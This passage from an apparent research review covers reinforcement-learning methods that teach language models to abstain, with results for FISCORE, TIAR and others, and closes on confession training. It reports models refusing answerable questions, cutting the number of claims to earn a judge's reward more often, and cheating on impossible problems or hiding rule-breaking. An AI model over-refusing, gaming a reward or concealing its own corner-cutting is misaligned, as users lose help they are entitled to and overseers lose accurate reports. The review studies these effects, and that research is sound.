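| R-Tuning | 26.3% | about 16% | 10.8% | about 21% |
| Group uncertainty reward | 47.3% | about 19% | 13.0% | about 20% |
| FISCORE | 61.7% | about 19% | 21.7% | about 23% |

FISCORE made only slightly more errors than R-Tuning and kept far more correct answers, 35 more per 100 questions on TriviaQA. It did more harm on Natural Questions, where the model lost 15 of its 37 correct answers, mostly by refusing to answer. On Pararel itself, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, probably because the second reward also trained the model to answer that kind of question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, losing almost nothing on TriviaQA and seven points on Natural Questions.

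An and Xu tested only on question-answering datasets. A model that learned to say "unsure" whenever its samples disagree could do badly on open-ended tasks such as writing poems, where good responses can differ in meaning, but they did not test this.

### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty

Another common reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It is the three-way reward with *c* = 0.5 on a different scale, so it favours abstaining when the chance of being right is below one half. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward for abstaining doesn't account for how hard each question is. Their method samples eight replies, computes *p̂*, the share of attempts that were correct, and adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the training signal for abstentions.

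Suppose one reply is correct, five are wrong and two abstain. The ordinary signal is each reply's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It is +2.12 for the correct reply, −0.71 for the wrong ones and +0.71 for the abstentions. TIAR raises the signal for abstentions to +1.37. If five replies had been correct and one wrong, TIAR would have lowered it from −0.71 to −1.37. Pan and colleagues apply this correction after computing the ordinary signal because an earlier version, which changed the reward itself, also weakened the signal for rare correct answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

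The correction is zero at *p̂* = 0.5, where the fixed reward already switches from favoring answers to favoring abstention. TIAR therefore strengthens both incentives without moving the threshold.

The results suggest that this matters little. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 656 questions and tested it on AbstentionBench. TIAR beat the fixed reward's F1 on 17 of 31 subsets, about what chance would give, and its average accuracy was 72.6% against 72.7%. Scaling the correction to 0.3 times its full size did clearly worse, while 0.5 times did about as well as the full correction. Because performance fell and then recovered as the correction grew, and each version was run only once, these differences look like variation between runs. The study doesn't report scores for the model before training or test coding and instruction following, so it can't show how much either reward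 reduced general ability.

### When abstention does not carry over

Reinforcement learning can also remove abstentions outside the training domain. *When Silence Is Golden* trained models on questions about dates with accompanying passages, giving a reward of 1 for a correct abstention and up to 2 for a correct answer. In the original easy set, 12.4% of questions had no answer. A model that can't tell which ones gains by abstaining only if its chance of answering an answerable question correctly is below about 7%, and the trained model rarely abstained. When 50% of questions had no answer, this threshold rose to 50%, and the model always abstained.

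The researchers also tested the 1.5B model, trained on the easy set, on three general question sets with some unanswerable questions. They counted abstentions before and after training:

| Test | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (240 unanswerable) | 36 → 5 | 267 → 1 |
| MMLU (240 unanswerable) | 18 → 8 | 103 → 1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (1,531 unanswerable) | 1,266 → 11 | 1,047 → 4 |

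The model declined 83% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions before training and under 1% afterwards. It also stopped refusing questions needlessly, so a test that measured only attempt rates would have shown an improvement. These tests were outside the training domain, but the study counted only abstentions on them, and it did not test coding or instruction following.

Abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained on a mix of mathematics, trivia and long answers, and gave a reward of 0.1 for a refusal, so refusing earns more than answering when the chance of success is below 10%. In one experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They advise developers to put the instruction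 in the system prompt.

A model that never abstains without the instruction may never earn a reward for abstaining. The result also qualifies the transfer that GracefulRL achieved, because all its AbstentionBench prompts kept the training format, which included a sentence about caution, and nobody has shown that the model would abstain without it. An operator who wants abstention only in some settings could use this dependence by leaving the instruction out elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the model kept its other abilities when the instruction was absent.

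### Shorter answers as a side effect

For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave the main reward only if a judge model found support for every claim. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims gets the reward 36% of the time, and one with 8 claims 66% of the time. The model can therefore get the reward more often by making fewer claims, even if each claim is no more likely to be right.

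Wang and colleagues' training shortened Qwen3-4B's answers on LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 22.6 claims to between 11 and 15, depending on the version of the training, even though it included a penalty for thin answers. The share of claims that were correct rose from 90% to 96% or 97%. Multiplying the two gives about 20 correct claims per answer before training and 11 to 14 afterwards, a loss that measuring only accuracy or only refusals would miss. They then tried a reward for matching the starting model's number of claims, which made the answers longer but less accurate. They also tried a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's, which hardly changed the length.

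### Rewarding confessions separately

All these rewards combine honesty and task success in one number, so a model can gain on one by giving up some of the other. Confession training tries to reward them separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession reporting how well it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a separate judge model scores the confession for accuracy, and the training rewards that accuracy whether or not the model broke a rule.

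A model can earn the full reward for its confession even when it is admitting that it invented a fact. In tests designed to provoke hallucinations about obscure facts or cheating on impossible problems, the model trained to confess did so much more often than the default model. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal.

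These results measure admissions, so they don't show whether the training changed task performance. The separate reward removes one cause of harm, because the model can't raise its confession score by giving a worse or more timid answer. But the same weights produce both the confession and the answer, so the training could still affect task performance. Checking this would require comparing coding, mathematics and instruction-following scores before and after the training.

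Confessions also have a limit that matters for abstention. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models fail to confess more often when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they did so intentionally. Many hallucinated answers are honest errors of this kind, in which the model treats a false fact as true and so does not recognize an error to confess.
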